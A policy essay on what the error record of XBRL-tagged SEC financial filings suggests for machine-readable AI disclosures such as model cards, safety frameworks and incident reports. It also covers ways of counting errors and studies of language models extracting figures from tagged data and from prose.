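# Machine-readable AI transparency disclosures: what the reliability record of tagged financial filings teaches

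## How tagged financial filings work, and which AI documents could follow them

A machine-readable disclosure is a public document whose contents are labeled so that software can find and identify a particular number or statement. Since 2009, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, has required public companies to label the figures in their financial statements in a format called XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language).

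AI developers also publish documents about themselves, including model descriptions, policies on dangerous capabilities, and incident reports. Most of this is ordinary prose in whatever layout the developer chooses, so comparing two documents takes careful reading. Developers could tag these documents the way companies tag their financial statements. Whether that would work is partly an empirical question, and financial filings provide evidence on it because researchers and regulators have had more than fifteen years to look for errors in the tags.

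A labelled document can contain tagging errors or misstatements. A company makes a tagging error if it correctly prints $100 million of sales in its report but attaches a label that makes software read the figure as $100 thousand. If the company made the sales up, the figure is a misstatement even when it is labelled perfectly, so better labelling cannot fix it.

### From a printed number to a fact

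The easiest way in is a worked example from XBRL International's *iXBRL tagging features*, draft guidance from the consortium that develops the standard. An invented company has a line for revenue in its income statement, and the number printed there for 2017 is 100. People reading the page fill in the rest from the headings. They can see that the amounts are in millions of US dollars and that the column covers one year. Software needs all of this spelled out, so whoever prepares the filing goes through it piece by piece:

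1. Select the value, which is just the characters "100" on the page.
2. Pick a tag from a published list. Here the tag is "Revenue".
3. Name the entity, meaning the company whose revenue it is. The example has a 20-character code from an international standard; SEC filers usually give a number that the SEC assigns to them.
4. Give the period, 1 January to 31 December 2017.
5. Give the unit, US dollars.
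6. Give the scale as a power of ten. The scale here is 6, so software multiplies 100 by 10⁶ and gets 100,000,000.
7. Give the sign, if the value is negative. Revenue is positive, so the preparer leaves this out.

XBRL calls the result a fact, even if it is false. Here, the fact is that this company had revenue of 100,000,000 US dollars in 2017. The preparer also states how accurate the number is, separately from its scale. For example, "$12.34 million" has a scale of 6 because the page shows millions, but it is accurate to the nearest $10,000. The preparer also has to name the number format, because "12,001" means twelve thousand and one to an American but could mean twelve and one thousandth to a German.

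The SEC's rule *Interactive Data To Improve Financial Reporting* (2009) uses a similar example, a company with $1,000,000 of net sales. It adds some context that matters in accounting: whether the figure is for a quarter or a year, whether it covers operations the company has since discontinued, and whether it is an actual result, a restated one or a forecast. Two numbers under the same tag are comparable only if these details match.

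The sign of a tagged number needs care because it can differ from the sign implied on the page. Income statements often print costs in brackets to show that they are subtracted. But the tag "Cost of sales" already means an amount spent, so the preparer enters it as a positive number. In XBRL International's example, a company reporting in millions of euros prints cost of sales of 30,435 in brackets, and the correct tagged value is plus 30,435,000,000. The company also prints a loss of 3,818 in brackets, but the correct value is minus 3,818,000,000, because that tag covers both profits and losses and only the sign distinguishes them.

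A tired preparer can easily enter a number with the wrong sign. Suppose a company has revenue of 100 and cost of sales of 60, so its gross profit is 40. If the preparer tags the cost as minus 60, software that subtracts costs from revenue computes 100 − (−60) and reports a gross profit of 160. The page still looks correct, so an investor reading it won't notice the error.

Tags can cover words as well as numbers. A preparer can tag a whole paragraph as the company's policy on valuing inventory, and can join separate pieces of text or leave out a sentence that doesn't belong. A preparer can also turn a sentence into a yes-or-no value. UK accounts, for example, have a legally required statement that part of the report on directors' pay has been properly prepared. In the guidance, the preparer tags that sentence and software extracts the value "true". That value shows only that the sentence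 appears in the report, not whether that part of the pay report was properly prepared. Tags on the promises in an AI company's safety policy would have the same limit.

### The list of tags, and what happens when a tag is missing

The published list of tags is called the taxonomy, and the SEC compared its entries to dictionary definitions. Each tag has a standard label, a definition and, where possible, a reference to the accounting rule behind it. The taxonomy also records relations between tags, such as gross profit equals revenue minus cost of sales. A computer can use these relations to check a filing's arithmetic.

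Companies have a good deal of freedom in how they present their accounts, so the taxonomy never covers everything. Suppose the invented company's income statement has "Operating revenues" where the taxonomy has "Revenue". The meaning is the same, so the company keeps the standard tag and changes its label. If the company also reports a kind of income that no tag in the taxonomy describes, it creates a custom tag, which the SEC also calls an extension. SEC staff say in *Tagging finance lease liability* (2022) that a filer may create a new tag only if the taxonomy has no appropriate one, and that an awkward standard label is not a good enough reason by itself.

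A custom tag keeps the filing faithful to what the company wrote, but it makes the filing harder to compare with others. Software can read the number under a custom tag but has no matching number from other companies.

The dictionary of tags, or taxonomy, needs regular updates. In 2006 the SEC hired XBRL US, the American branch of the consortium, to write a taxonomy that fitted US accounting rules. The Financial Accounting Foundation (2010) announced in February 2010 that it would take over maintenance together with the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which it oversees and which writes those rules. The taxonomy had about 15,000 tags at the time, according to XBRL US (2010). The FASB updates it for new accounting standards, and the SEC decides whether to accept the result, most recently in March 2026 (XBRL International, *SEC accepts FASB's 2026 taxonomies*, 2026). This arrangement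 is convenient because the organisation that changes what a term means in accounting also changes its tag.

Filers submit their filings to the SEC through EDGAR, its electronic filing system, which runs technical checks on them and then makes them available to the public for free. People use the filings, at least through software. In the second quarter of 2017, users opened individual XBRL exhibits of financial statements about 53.1 million times, from only about 149,000 internet addresses, according to the SEC's *Inline XBRL Filing of Tagged Data* (2018).

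### From volunteers to a mandate

From 2005, the SEC let companies voluntarily submit XBRL versions of their statements alongside the normal ones, using an early taxonomy that lacked many of the tags needed for footnotes. The SEC reported that by January 2009, 125 large and varied companies had submitted a little over 540 reports. US banking regulators required the format, and had been getting quarterly XBRL reports from roughly 8,200 institutions since 2006.

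The 2009 rule made XBRL compulsory for public companies in three steps. It first applied to about 500 companies with more than $5 billion of shares in public hands, starting with periods that ended on or after 15 June 2009. The other large companies followed a year later, and everyone else a year after that. The SEC also phased in the detail. At first, a company tagged each footnote as a single block of text. After a year, it also had to tag the individual amounts inside the footnotes, but tagging narrative passages stayed optional. The rule required companies to provide existing disclosures in a second format, without changing what they had to disclose.

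Each company filed its report as an ordinary web page and attached the second format, a separate XBRL file, as an exhibit. For the invented company, "100" would appear on the page and 100000000 in the exhibit, and a person had to make sure that the two agreed. In 2009 the SEC expected that most filers would at first prepare the exhibit as an extra step after finishing their statements, which tends to cause copying mistakes.

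By 2018 some observers were complaining that the data was poor, expensive to produce and little used, though others told the SEC that costs were falling and quality was improving. The SEC responded with Inline XBRL, in which the preparer wraps invisible labels around the printed figures in a web page, such as "100". A browser can then display the number and XBRL software can extract the fact from the same file. The SEC's *Inline XBRL* describes the agency's viewer, where a reader can click on a tagged figure to see its definition, its period and a link to the accounting guidance.

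Inline XBRL eliminates the second copy of each number, which removes one source of disagreement between the page and the data. It does little about the other sources, because a person still chooses the tag, scale and sign, and can choose them wrongly even when the number on the page is correct.

The largest companies moved to Inline XBRL for periods ending on or after 15 June 2019, the next tier in 2020 and the rest in 2021, according to Deloitte's *SEC Requires the Use of Inline XBRL in Certain Filings*. The SEC has since extended tagging beyond financial statements to other disclosures, including those about cybersecurity and insider-trading arrangements. According to the SEC staff's *Semi-Annual Report to Congress Regarding Public and Internal Use of Machine-Readable Data* (2026), 43 of the 55 forms, schedules and statements under the main disclosure provisions now require at least some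 machine-readable data.

The volunteer period seems to me the part of this history most likely to repeat itself in AI.

Over about four years, 125 companies accepted invitations to tag their filings voluntarily. In 2017, with the tagging mandate fully in force, about 8,315 companies filed annual or quarterly reports. AI developers have so far published disclosures mostly by choice, though some laws now require parts of them.

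### Three AI documents

The candidates for tagging on the AI side are model cards, safety frameworks and incident reports.

A model card is a developer's description of what one of its models is for, how it scored on tests and where it fails. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the idea in 2018 as a list of questions for developers to answer. They wrote mainly for other researchers, but customers, journalists and regulators now read the cards. Some cards are short web pages, while others, which developers tend to call system cards, are long PDFs. Anthropic's system cards for its Claude models can run past a hundred pages. The original questions were open-ended, so developers answer different ones. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that Meta's card for Llama 2 had most of the original headings but no answers to several of the detailed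 questions beneath them.

Part of the model card is already structured. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, builds each model's page from a text file with a block of metadata at the top. The developer fills in fields such as the licence, the languages and the training datasets. The site can then show a visitor every model whose licence field holds "apache-2.0". This is a simple form of tagging, in which the field name is the tag and the model is the entity. But the passages on risks and limits, which a regulator would care about most, are free text below the block.

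A safety framework is a developer's policy on dangerous capabilities. In its Preparedness Framework, for example, OpenAI names kinds of capability that could cause severe harm, sets thresholds for them, and describes the safeguards it will put in place when a model crosses one. The developer writes the framework for governments, the public, and its own staff, who have to follow it. The document is prose with a few tables, and software could reliably pick out very little beyond the date and version number. The content is also harder to tag than a number such as revenue, because a typical commitment has a condition, an action and some room for judgment.

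Incident reports have the most varied authors. A developer may write one for an authority, or a user or journalist may write one for the public. The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a nonprofit, is probably the easiest source to examine. Its editors group news reports about an event under one numbered entry, with a date, a short description and fields for the alleged developer, the alleged deployer and the people harmed. So incident reports can already resemble a completed form, at least when an editor has filled in the fields. It is harder to agree on what counts as one incident and how to classify it.

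### The comparison with financial reporting

Bommasani and colleagues wanted developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products, to publish regular reports built around 100 fixed items, from training data to the effects of use. They looked at how other industries report, including finance. For finance, they described the annual and quarterly reports that companies owe the SEC, the extra report companies file after a sudden event such as a bankruptcy, the common accounting standards, and the body that sets standards for auditors, but they did not discuss the tagging of filings. They valued the audit standards for making audits consistent and trustworthy. Congress and the president created the SEC after the 1929 crash and the audit body after the Enron scandal, which Bommasani and colleagues saw as good precedent for government stepping in where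 an industry discloses too little.

They copied fairly general ideas from finance. They wanted comprehensive reports published on a schedule, before anything has gone wrong, and thought a system like the US drug regulator's database of adverse events could complement them. They based their six specific design principles on the reports in which social media companies describe content removals and government requests for data. Three of the principles reflect strengths of the better reports, which put the information in one place, structure it clearly and give enough context to interpret it. The other three address what the reports generally lacked. The companies chose for themselves what to report, didn't report it in a standard form, and often failed to explain how they had calculated their numbers.

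US financial filings do fairly well on that second group. The SEC and the FASB decide what a company reports, the taxonomy gives it a standard form, and accounting rules govern how it is calculated. Finance is therefore a more useful precedent for tagging than the paper's brief treatment suggests.

The paper also shows why an AI test score needs context as much as a revenue figure does. Google compared its Gemini model with OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge. Gemini's score came from a set-up that had the model reason step by step before answering, while GPT-4's came from a standard one, with five worked examples in the prompt and no step-by-step reasoning. Both numbers could correctly be tagged "MMLU score", but a program that ranked models by that tag would mislead its users. Bommasani and colleagues also suggested that when a developer declines to disclose something,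 it should keep the field and mark the information as unavailable, preferably with a reason. This suits a tagged format well, because software otherwise can't distinguish a refusal from an oversight.

Tim Bernard, a technology policy analyst, was less impressed by the parallel. He pointed out in *Constructing Transparency Reporting for AI Foundation Models* (2024) that governments built the financial regimes after scandals, when they had a much clearer idea of what they needed to know. Governments have no comparable list of proven needs for AI, so finance offers limited help in deciding what developers should disclose.

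Bernard's point seems right about the content of disclosures, but it applies less to the mechanics, since a wrong scale or a missing tag causes the same trouble in any document. It also affects how to read the error rates from finance. The SEC added tags to disclosures that companies already had to make, under accounting definitions that professionals had argued over for decades. An AI scheme would have to settle its definitions and its tags at the same time, so its early filings would probably contain more mistakes than the financial ones did.

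## Counting errors: how often tagged filings are wrong

Researchers began counting tagging errors while the SEC's programme was still voluntary. Errors were very common at first and became less so, but they never went away. It is hard to be more exact because some researchers compared filings with the printed report by hand, while others ran automatic tests that kept changing.

### The first counts

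Bartley, Chen and Taylor (2011), in *A comparison of XBRL filings to corporate 10-Ks*, studied the first 22 US companies that voluntarily submitted fairly complete annual statements in XBRL in 2006. They opened each statement in the SEC's viewer, compared it with the company's official annual report (the 10-K), and traced any difference back to the XBRL file. In 2008 they did the same for the 11 companies that had filed every year since.

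The three authors report in *Avoiding Common Errors of XBRL Implementation* (Journal of Accountancy, 2010) that in both years almost all the companies had made significant errors that the later mandatory rules wouldn't have allowed. They found missing and wrong amounts, flipped signs, duplicates and wrong labels. One company typed too many zeros and turned millions into billions, according to NC State's *Accuracy Essential to XBRL Financial Filing Program*. But errors fell over time, and the three authors concluded that the voluntary programme had been a success.

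The sample was small, at twenty-two companies, and they were using early software and an early taxonomy. But the method was good, because a person who compares the data with the document can catch errors that no automatic test is designed to detect. Most of the later, much larger counts lack that check.

*Does it add up?* (Debreceny, Farewell and colleagues, 2010) tested only the arithmetic in the first compulsory filings, which came from 400 large companies. In a quarter of the filings, at least one reported total didn't match the sum of its parts. Each tag for an amount of money carries an assumption about whether the amount is a debit or a credit, and the main cause of the errors was that companies entered values whose sign conflicted with that assumption.

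A filing can pass this test and still contain many errors, because two mistakes may cancel out and some figures aren't part of any total. The share of those filings with errors was therefore probably higher than a quarter.

In the best-known early count, XBRL US had run an automatic tool over about 3,400 filings by 29 September 2010 and found 18,695 errors. About two-thirds were negative values where the tool expected positive ones. The next most common error, about a fifth as frequent, was leaving out a required value such as total assets or earnings per share. The tool didn't check for unnecessary custom tags, which XBRL US expected to become much more common as companies began tagging the details of their footnotes.

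Du, Vasarhelyi and Zheng (2013), in *XBRL mandate: thousands of filing errors and so what?*, found that errors per compulsory filing fell as companies gained experience.

### Later counts

Calcbench, a company that sells data drawn from tagged filings, produced several error figures in the mid-2010s that are hard to reconcile. *Calcbench Analysis Shows SEC XBRL Filing Errors* reports sign errors in about 50% of filings, scale errors in 8% to 12%, and errors in basic document information, such as the fiscal year, in about 3%. But Audit Analytics' *Missing XBRL and Late Filings* cites a Calcbench study in which at most one company in eight had any error. And in 2015 a Calcbench co-founder told Compliance Week that scale errors were the most common problem, which doesn't fit the 50% figure for sign errors either. Presumably Calcbench ran different tests each time, so any one of these percentages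 means little without a description of the test behind it.

Most of the newer figures come from the Data Quality Committee, which XBRL US set up in 2015. Its members include securities analysts, filing companies and their filing agents, and it publishes free automatic checks. XBRL US's *Success Builds Momentum to Enact Additional Rules and Improve Element Selection Process* (2016) reported that errors of the kinds covered by the Committee's first rules fell by 64% in a year. In about 2020, the Committee found at least one error in 34% of the most recent SEC filings, though many of the errors were minor ones among thousands of tagged items, according to XBRL International's *Why Tagging Errors mean Trouble*.

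The most detailed recent counts are in XBRL US's *Data Quality Committee Joint Meeting with SEC Staff* (2024). They cover the first half of 2024. The five rules that caught the most errors were these:

| What the rule looks for | Errors |
|---|---|
| A custom tag for basic and diluted earnings per share | 3,257 |
| Items presented wrongly in the cash-flow statement | 2,542 |
| Relations between tags that suggest the filer picked a wrong one | 2,213 |
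| Wrong use of tags meant for the changeover to a new accounting standard | 1,295 |
| Financial statement figures that don't add up | 1,276 |

The errors in this table total 10,583. The Committee put them at over 35% of all errors, so its rules caught at most about 30,000 in those six months. Wrong signs dominated the count in 2010, while most of the errors in this table involve the choice or arrangement of tags. Some of that change must be real, but some arises because the Committee checks for things that the 2010 tool did not.

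XBRL US's *Data Quality Committee Joint Meeting with SEC Staff* (2025) lists the same five rules at the top for all of 2024, but doesn't give the totals. In both meetings, the Committee noted a higher error rate among foreign companies that report under international accounting standards.

*The Capital Market Effects of Machine-Readable Data Errors* (Foshag, 2025) compared annual reports that broke the Committee's rules with reports that didn't. Foshag found no evidence that the errors left some investors better informed than others or made share prices slower to reflect the news. The main explanation was that breaking a rule was only weakly linked to any material loss of precision in the numbers investors care about.

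This is a good reason not to treat 30,000 rule violations as 30,000 harmful mistakes, but it is less informative about errors that the rules miss. If a company picks a plausible but wrong tag and the sums still work, its report could easily end up in the error-free group in Foshag's comparison.

### How the errors arise

Nearly all of the errors in these studies involve a wrong scale, sign, date or tag, or a tag that is missing altogether.

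A preparer who forgets that a table is in thousands or millions makes a scale error, one of the ten in Cooley's *The Ten Most Common XBRL Errors for Form 10-Ks*, and the tagged numbers are too small. Scale errors can also make numbers too large. Fortune's *One step backward for corporate accountability* (2014) describes a filing in which the bank Pinnacle Financial Partners overstated dozens of numbers by a factor of 1,000.

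Scale errors have been surprisingly persistent. In August 2025, SEC staff were still finding them in the "public float", the market value of shares held by outside investors, according to Morrison's *XBRL Errors* (2025). The Data Quality Committee approved a rule for that one figure in October 2025, sixteen years into the mandate. Europe had the American experience to learn from, but its new tagged filings also contained scaling errors, according to CFA Institute's *For the EU, Lessons to Be Learned about Digital Filings* (2021).

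Sign errors mostly come from the brackets around costs, as in the earlier example of cost of sales. But some items have no natural sign. The change in working capital in a cash-flow statement, for instance, can be an increase or a decrease, so the preparer has to work out from the tag's definition which one counts as positive.

XBRL International's *SEC staff flag dating woes* quotes an SEC staff reminder that lists several causes of wrong dates. Some filers leave the previous filing's dates on new figures. Others put the wrong year on last year's column, or use 31 December when the company's financial year ends in June. Financial Executives International describes companies that forget to update the date on their share count. It also reports that problems in this kind of basic information fell from nearly 5% of filings to about 2%.

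Choosing the wrong tag is a subtler mistake. Bartley and colleagues counted more than 50 tags for interest income and more than 20 for cash. In one of their examples, a company picks "Inventory, Finished Goods" although the taxonomy has a tag for petroleum inventory. The number is right and the page looks fine, so a user would notice the error only by comparing the tag's definition with the original statements. A preparer who can't find the right tag may also create an unnecessary custom one.

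A missing tag is hard to detect unless someone has decided in advance what should be there. XBRL US's *Data Quality Committee Meeting Notes* (2025) record that in October 2025 the Committee approved a rule to identify companies that report figures for separate business segments but never tag how many segments they have. The Committee had amended the rule to account for a flag for companies that don't disclose the number, similar to the marking Bommasani and colleagues suggested for AI developers.

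Similar errors can occur in model cards. A developer can enter a test score of 87% as 87 or as 0.87. A developer who starts from the previous model's card can leave an old score under the new model's name. If the taxonomy has five tags for variants of one test, somebody will choose the wrong one.

Many of these mistakes spread by copying, because preparers rarely start from an empty file. Journal of Accountancy describes volunteers who used their first XBRL document as the template for later ones, so a wrong tag came back every year. Copying also leaves dates from the previous period in new filings.

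Errors also spread between companies. In the first years most filers left the tagging to financial printers, firms that format and submit reports for many clients. XBRL US noticed that each printer applied its own process to all its clients, so the clients shared its mistakes. In March 2025 the Committee reported the same problem, saying that one service provider accounted for a majority of the errors under the rule on cash-flow presentation. If that was true of the 2,542 errors in the first half of 2024, at least 1,272 of them came from a single firm's process.

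When one firm's process causes a thousand errors, a regulator can fix them all by persuading that firm to change it. But those errors are not a thousand separate pieces of evidence about how careful companies are. The same problem could arise with AI developers if many of them use the same software to run tests or fill in model cards, because one wrong default setting would appear in every card.

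### Errors per what?

XBRL US counted 18,695 errors in about 1.6 million facts from about 3,400 filings. That is about 1.2% of facts, or 5.5 errors per filing. The data look fairly clean by the first measure and very poor by the second because the average filing had about 470 facts, so even a low error rate per fact produced several errors per filing.

Now take a model card with 150 facts and suppose that each has a 1.2% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, meaning that one mistake doesn't make another more likely, the chance that a given fact is right is 0.988. The chance that all 150 are right is 0.988 multiplied by itself 150 times:

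0.988¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.16

So the card has about an 84% chance of containing at least one error, and on average it contains 1.8.

The average of 1.8 holds however the errors arise, but the 84% assumes that errors are independent, and the copying described above makes them far from independent. Pinnacle's dozens of errors, for example, were related, since they all multiplied a number by 1,000.

The same error rate per fact can affect many model cards or only a few, depending on whether the errors cluster. Suppose 100 model cards contain 150 facts each, and 1.2% of the 15,000 facts are wrong. If the 180 errors are independent, about 84 of the cards have at least one. If the errors instead come from wrong scale settings that each spoil a whole table of 30 scores, there are only six mistakes, and at most six cards contain errors.

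Differences between developers have a similar effect. If half the developers make no errors and the other half get 2.4% of facts wrong, the average is again 1.2%, but only about 49% of cards have an error.

So nobody can work out the share of faulty documents from the error rate per fact, or the other way round, and both have to be measured. Judging by the share of faulty documents also penalises long ones, since a card with 300 facts has more chances to contain an error than a card with 20. A developer could get a cleaner record by disclosing less.

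A bare count of errors has further problems. It rises every winter because most companies file their annual reports in the first quarter, and annual reports contain more figures than quarterly ones. The count also rises when someone adds a test. The Committee published more rules on negative values in early 2017, and XBRL US's *Check your work* attributes an apparent increase in errors that year to them. The count falls when the Committee narrows a rule that has been flagging correct filings, as it did with several rules at a meeting in October 2025. Someone at that meeting also pointed out that a company that amends an old filing can break a rule that didn't exist when it first filed.

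Even errors per fact may not be a fair way to compare filings. Companies with complicated businesses need more tags, and the extra tags are often the difficult ones. *Noise-Robust Financial Numerical Entity Attribute Tagging* (2026) cites research showing that filings with more tags are more likely to contain misstatements. Complexity probably explains much of that, since accountants at a complicated business have more chances to make mistakes before anyone starts tagging.

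### Counting the checks that filings pass

In September 2024 the Committee described a plan to improve its own figures. It had been counting failures. It now intended to count, for each rule, the filings that ran the check and passed as well. The failure rate would then be:

failures ÷ (failures + passes)

Suppose that 6,000 companies file reports, 200 of them have a particular kind of lease, and 40 of those 200 tag it wrongly. The error rate among companies that could make the mistake is 20%, and a regulator should probably rewrite the guidance. Dividing the 40 errors by all 6,000 filings gives a rate of only 0.7%, which makes the problem look minor because it counts 5,800 companies that had no such lease to tag.

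The same calculation deals with the seasonal problem, because passes rise along with failures in the first quarter. Each rule also has its own failure rate, so adding new rules doesn't make the older rates look worse.

Counting passes doesn't help with clustering, since one provider's fault would still produce hundreds of failures. A pass also means only that a filing satisfied the rule being checked. The company with the wrong inventory tag would pass a check on whether its assets add up. The plan was still good, though the notes of the Committee's March and October 2025 meetings don't include any counts of passes.

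### Has anyone checked model cards?

Bartley and colleagues checked annual reports by comparing each published value with its source. The studies below check model cards in several ways, but none does this for developers' own cards.

*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) comes closest, although a language model wrote the cards. It describes MCGENIE, a tool that drafts model cards and cites sources for what it writes. Human-style checking found 54% of the cards fully correct. The median faulty card had one wrong section or subsection out of a possible 34. Nearly half of the cards had an error, but the great majority of sections were correct, so the error rate again depends on whether one counts cards or sections. Many of the errors were plain mismatches with the cited source, often over a number. About 23% were claims that the source didn't support.

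In a few cases the sources disagreed. The card for Whisper large-v3, a speech recognition model from OpenAI, listed 80 frequency channels for its audio input and cited the Whisper paper. That paper covers earlier versions, and large-v3 uses 128 channels. Checking the card against the cited paper would not have caught the error.

In *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025), Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues tested 500 popular Hugging Face models that classify text as positive, negative or neutral. About 60% of the model cards gave no score. Among the models they could compare, about 88% did worse in the new tests than their cards reported, and the paper concludes that 88% of model authors overstate performance.

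The conclusion doesn't follow, because almost none of the cards gave details of their test data, so the researchers used other data from similar domains. A model could easily score 90% on product reviews and 70% on tweets, and a card that reported the 90% would be accurate. The study does show that users shouldn't expect the score on the card when they run the model on their own data. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites earlier work that similarly found a significant gap between providers' claims and performance in independent use.

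*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) compared published scores with each other, using about 102,000 results for 5,816 models from leaderboards, developers and other sources. For 98.2% of the combinations of a model and a test, only one party had reported a score, so there was nothing to compare it with. Among the combinations reported by more than one party, scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 7.2% of cases. Among only those groups of results in which different organisations had used the same metric, the share was 94 out of 181, or 51.9%. These two percentages could be used to support opposite judgments of AI reporting.

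Neither figure is an error rate, because the organisations may have used different set-ups, as in Google's comparison of Gemini with GPT-4. Readers usually can't find out whether they did, because in 96.5% of cases the published record lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of the model's answers. For the 180 combinations that both developers and outsiders had reported, outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the basic settings on average and developers none.

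### What an AI scheme should publish from the start

Finance had years of tagged filings before anyone proposed a decent denominator. A scheme for AI disclosures could publish the following from its first day:

1. The number of disclosures and the number of facts in them, with both the error rate per fact and the share of disclosures that have any error.
2. For every automatic check, how many disclosures passed, how many failed, and how many the check didn't apply to. When the operator adds or changes a check, it should rerun the new version on old disclosures, so that a stricter test doesn't look like a decline in quality.
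3. Errors by kind, and by the software, template or contractor behind them. The operator should also estimate how many separate mistakes the errors come from.
4. Empty fields, with separate counts for those that a developer marked as withheld and those that it left blank without explanation.
5. The size of each error, and whether correcting it would change a conclusion. A benchmark score that is off by 0.1 points rarely matters, but it might if it moves a model across a threshold in the developer's safety framework.
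6. The results of a regular hand check, in which people compare a random sample of facts with the original test records.

The hand check costs the most, and operators will be most tempted to skip it, but it is the only item on the list that would catch a plausible number under a plausible but wrong tag. It doesn't have to be huge. If checkers examine 300 independent facts and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%.

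To check 300 facts, it is much better to take one from each of 300 cards than all 150 from each of two, which would mostly show how careful two developers were. If one contractor prepared 200 of the 300 cards, the checkers should report its results separately.

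## Deciding whether to tag at all now that AI can read prose

A disclosure scheme without tags would have no tagging errors. AI developers could keep publishing prose, and anyone who wanted data could have a language model extract it. This has become a realistic option since 2009, so whoever designs a disclosure scheme has to decide whether to require tags before deciding which ones.

The US Financial Data Transparency Act of 2022 has a definition of machine-readable data that helps to compare the two options. According to the SEC staff's report to Congress, data qualifies if a computer can easily process it "without human intervention while ensuring no semantic meaning is lost". Prose now arguably meets the first condition, since a language model can pull a figure out of a PDF unaided. The second is harder to meet, because the model has to extract the same amount, unit and date that the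 company meant.

### The case for prose

Publishing prose takes a developer no extra work, because it has to write the document anyway. Nobody has to maintain a taxonomy or risk picking the wrong tag from it. Prose is also better for answering new questions, because tags cover only what somebody thought to ask about in advance. If a regulator wants to know in 2028 how developers tested for some new danger, a model can search all the old system cards for it.

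Models can also read financial reports well. Jan Spörer tested eleven of them on questions about companies' annual reports, according to the University of St. Gallen's *New benchmark shows AI understands finance but is often blind*. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 91.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 82.8% for people, and made up information in only 3.2% of its answers. That model dates from 2025, and much stronger ones are available now.

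AI models can sometimes make up for bad tagging. *Improving the Completeness and Comparability of Segment Disclosures* (2026) uses them to recover figures for companies' separate lines of business, and identifies inconsistent tagging as a weakness of the XBRL data.

Tags help only if software reads them. When the AI search company Perplexity added SEC filings to its product, its model appeared to use only the human-readable web pages and other people's analysis, according to XBRL International's *Beyond the hype*. It seemed to ignore the tags that companies had paid to add to those filings.

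### The case for tags

XBRL's supporters think AI makes tags more valuable. XBRL US's *XBRL MCP* (2026) argues that a language model connected to tagged filings gives more accurate and consistent answers than one reading raw documents. XBRL US promotes the standard and would be expected to argue this, but there is independent evidence too.

The largest test is *Can AI be trusted with financial data?* (2025), by Marcelo Farr, William Johnson, Ariel Markelevich and Alexis Montecinos. They asked a language model for 26 items, such as total assets and current income tax expense, from a random sample of 5,000 annual reports that companies filed with the SEC between 2014 and 2023. They gave the model the information as plain text, as a web page (HTML) or as XBRL. The table combines the overall error rates from Lugo's *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds* with the breakdown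 in Markelevich (2025).

| | Plain text | HTML | XBRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate, all items | 18.24% | 15.75% | 9.19% |
| Error rate, main financial statements | 16.99% | 14.70% | 9.46% |
| Error rate, notes to the statements | 29.19% | 28.45% | 7.37% |
| Scale errors | 8.16% | 5.81% | 0.11% |

The last row explains most of the first. In a web page, the words "in thousands" may stand well away from the number they apply to, and a model can miss them. XBRL gives the amount in plain dollars, so there is nothing to miss. If you subtract the scale errors, the remaining error rates are about 10.1% for text, 9.9% for HTML and 9.1% for XBRL. So nearly nine-tenths of XBRL's advantage came from getting the scale right. (The subtraction is rough, since the figures come from two accounts published months apart.)

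This counts against the more ambitious claims about XBRL, because a company could get much of the same benefit by printing its numbers in full.

The notes to the financial statements are probably a better guide to AI documents than the main statements are, because the numbers in a system card, like those in the notes, are scattered through a long text. XBRL cut the error rate for items in the notes by more than 20 percentage points. These items barely affect the overall error rates because they seem to have made up only about a tenth of the answers, judging by how close the overall rates are to those for the main statements.

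Invented numbers were rare, at under 2% when the model was given the filing. When it made a mistake, it had usually picked a real but wrong figure, misread the scale, or confused one line item with another. It made more mistakes with larger and more complicated companies, which are the ones most investors care about.

Neither Lugo nor Markelevich gives the version of the model. Markelevich calls it "untrained", presumably meaning that it had no special training for this task. The researchers later repeated the analysis with a newer version of Google's Gemini, which made more mistakes in some areas, especially with HTML. Markelevich concluded that newer models aren't necessarily better. That is true, but one rerun is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

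Even the XBRL result isn't very good. Someone who used this model to compare 20 companies on a single figure would get about two of them wrong with XBRL, three with HTML and nearly four with plain text. Some of those errors may be disagreements about definitions if the researchers took the correct answers from the commercial databases they used, since such databases often adjust what companies report. The obvious remedy is to use ordinary software instead of a language model. Software that looks up the tag for total assets returns the tagged number every time, so its answer is wrong only when the filing is wrong.

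### Finding the number and reading it

*Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets* (Du and Tang, 2025) reports an experiment that should worry anyone who wants to build a big taxonomy. Du and Tang wrote 432 questions about 97 annual reports, covering total assets, net income and three simple ratios. Six models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, answered every question twelve times, with the evidence presented differently each time, for a total of 31,104 answers. An answer counted as correct only if it had the right value and unit and cited evidence for every number it needed.

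The models scored 47.2% when given passages that an ordinary keyword search had picked from the web page. Preserving the rows and cells of the tables raised this to 58.8%. The models scored 94.2% when given all of the filing's XBRL facts.

The apparent advantage of tags nearly disappeared when Du and Tang gave the models just the facts they needed, in about 14 words. The models then scored 99.5% with text, 99.6% with XBRL and 99.3% with JSON, a common format that pairs field names with values and here had no taxonomy behind it. Adding about 1,700 words of other material from the same filing did not lower the scores.

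The models read well once they had the right evidence, so their errors came from the search and the jumbled tables. Two-thirds of the errors in Spörer's test also came from failing to retrieve the right information. On this evidence, a tag is useful mainly because it lets software locate the number.

There are two reasons to keep the taxonomy for now. First, someone has to produce those 14 words, and a short text that gives one number with its date and unit is already close to a tagged fact. Second, each question was about a single report. A shared taxonomy is meant for comparing many companies, and Du and Tang didn't test that.

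### Results from later in 2026

In a July 2026 pilot by the consultancy Tesseract, reported in *Does structured data actually help AI read company accounts?*, a mid-sized open model extracted figures from three UK companies' reports with 88.9% accuracy from XBRL, 86.7% from PDF text and 80.0% from HTML. With 45 answers per format, XBRL beat PDF by one answer, and it used 2.9 times as many tokens, the pieces of text that users of AI models usually pay for. The pilot is far too small to be conclusive, but it suggests that a designer shouldn't count on a large advantage from tagging.

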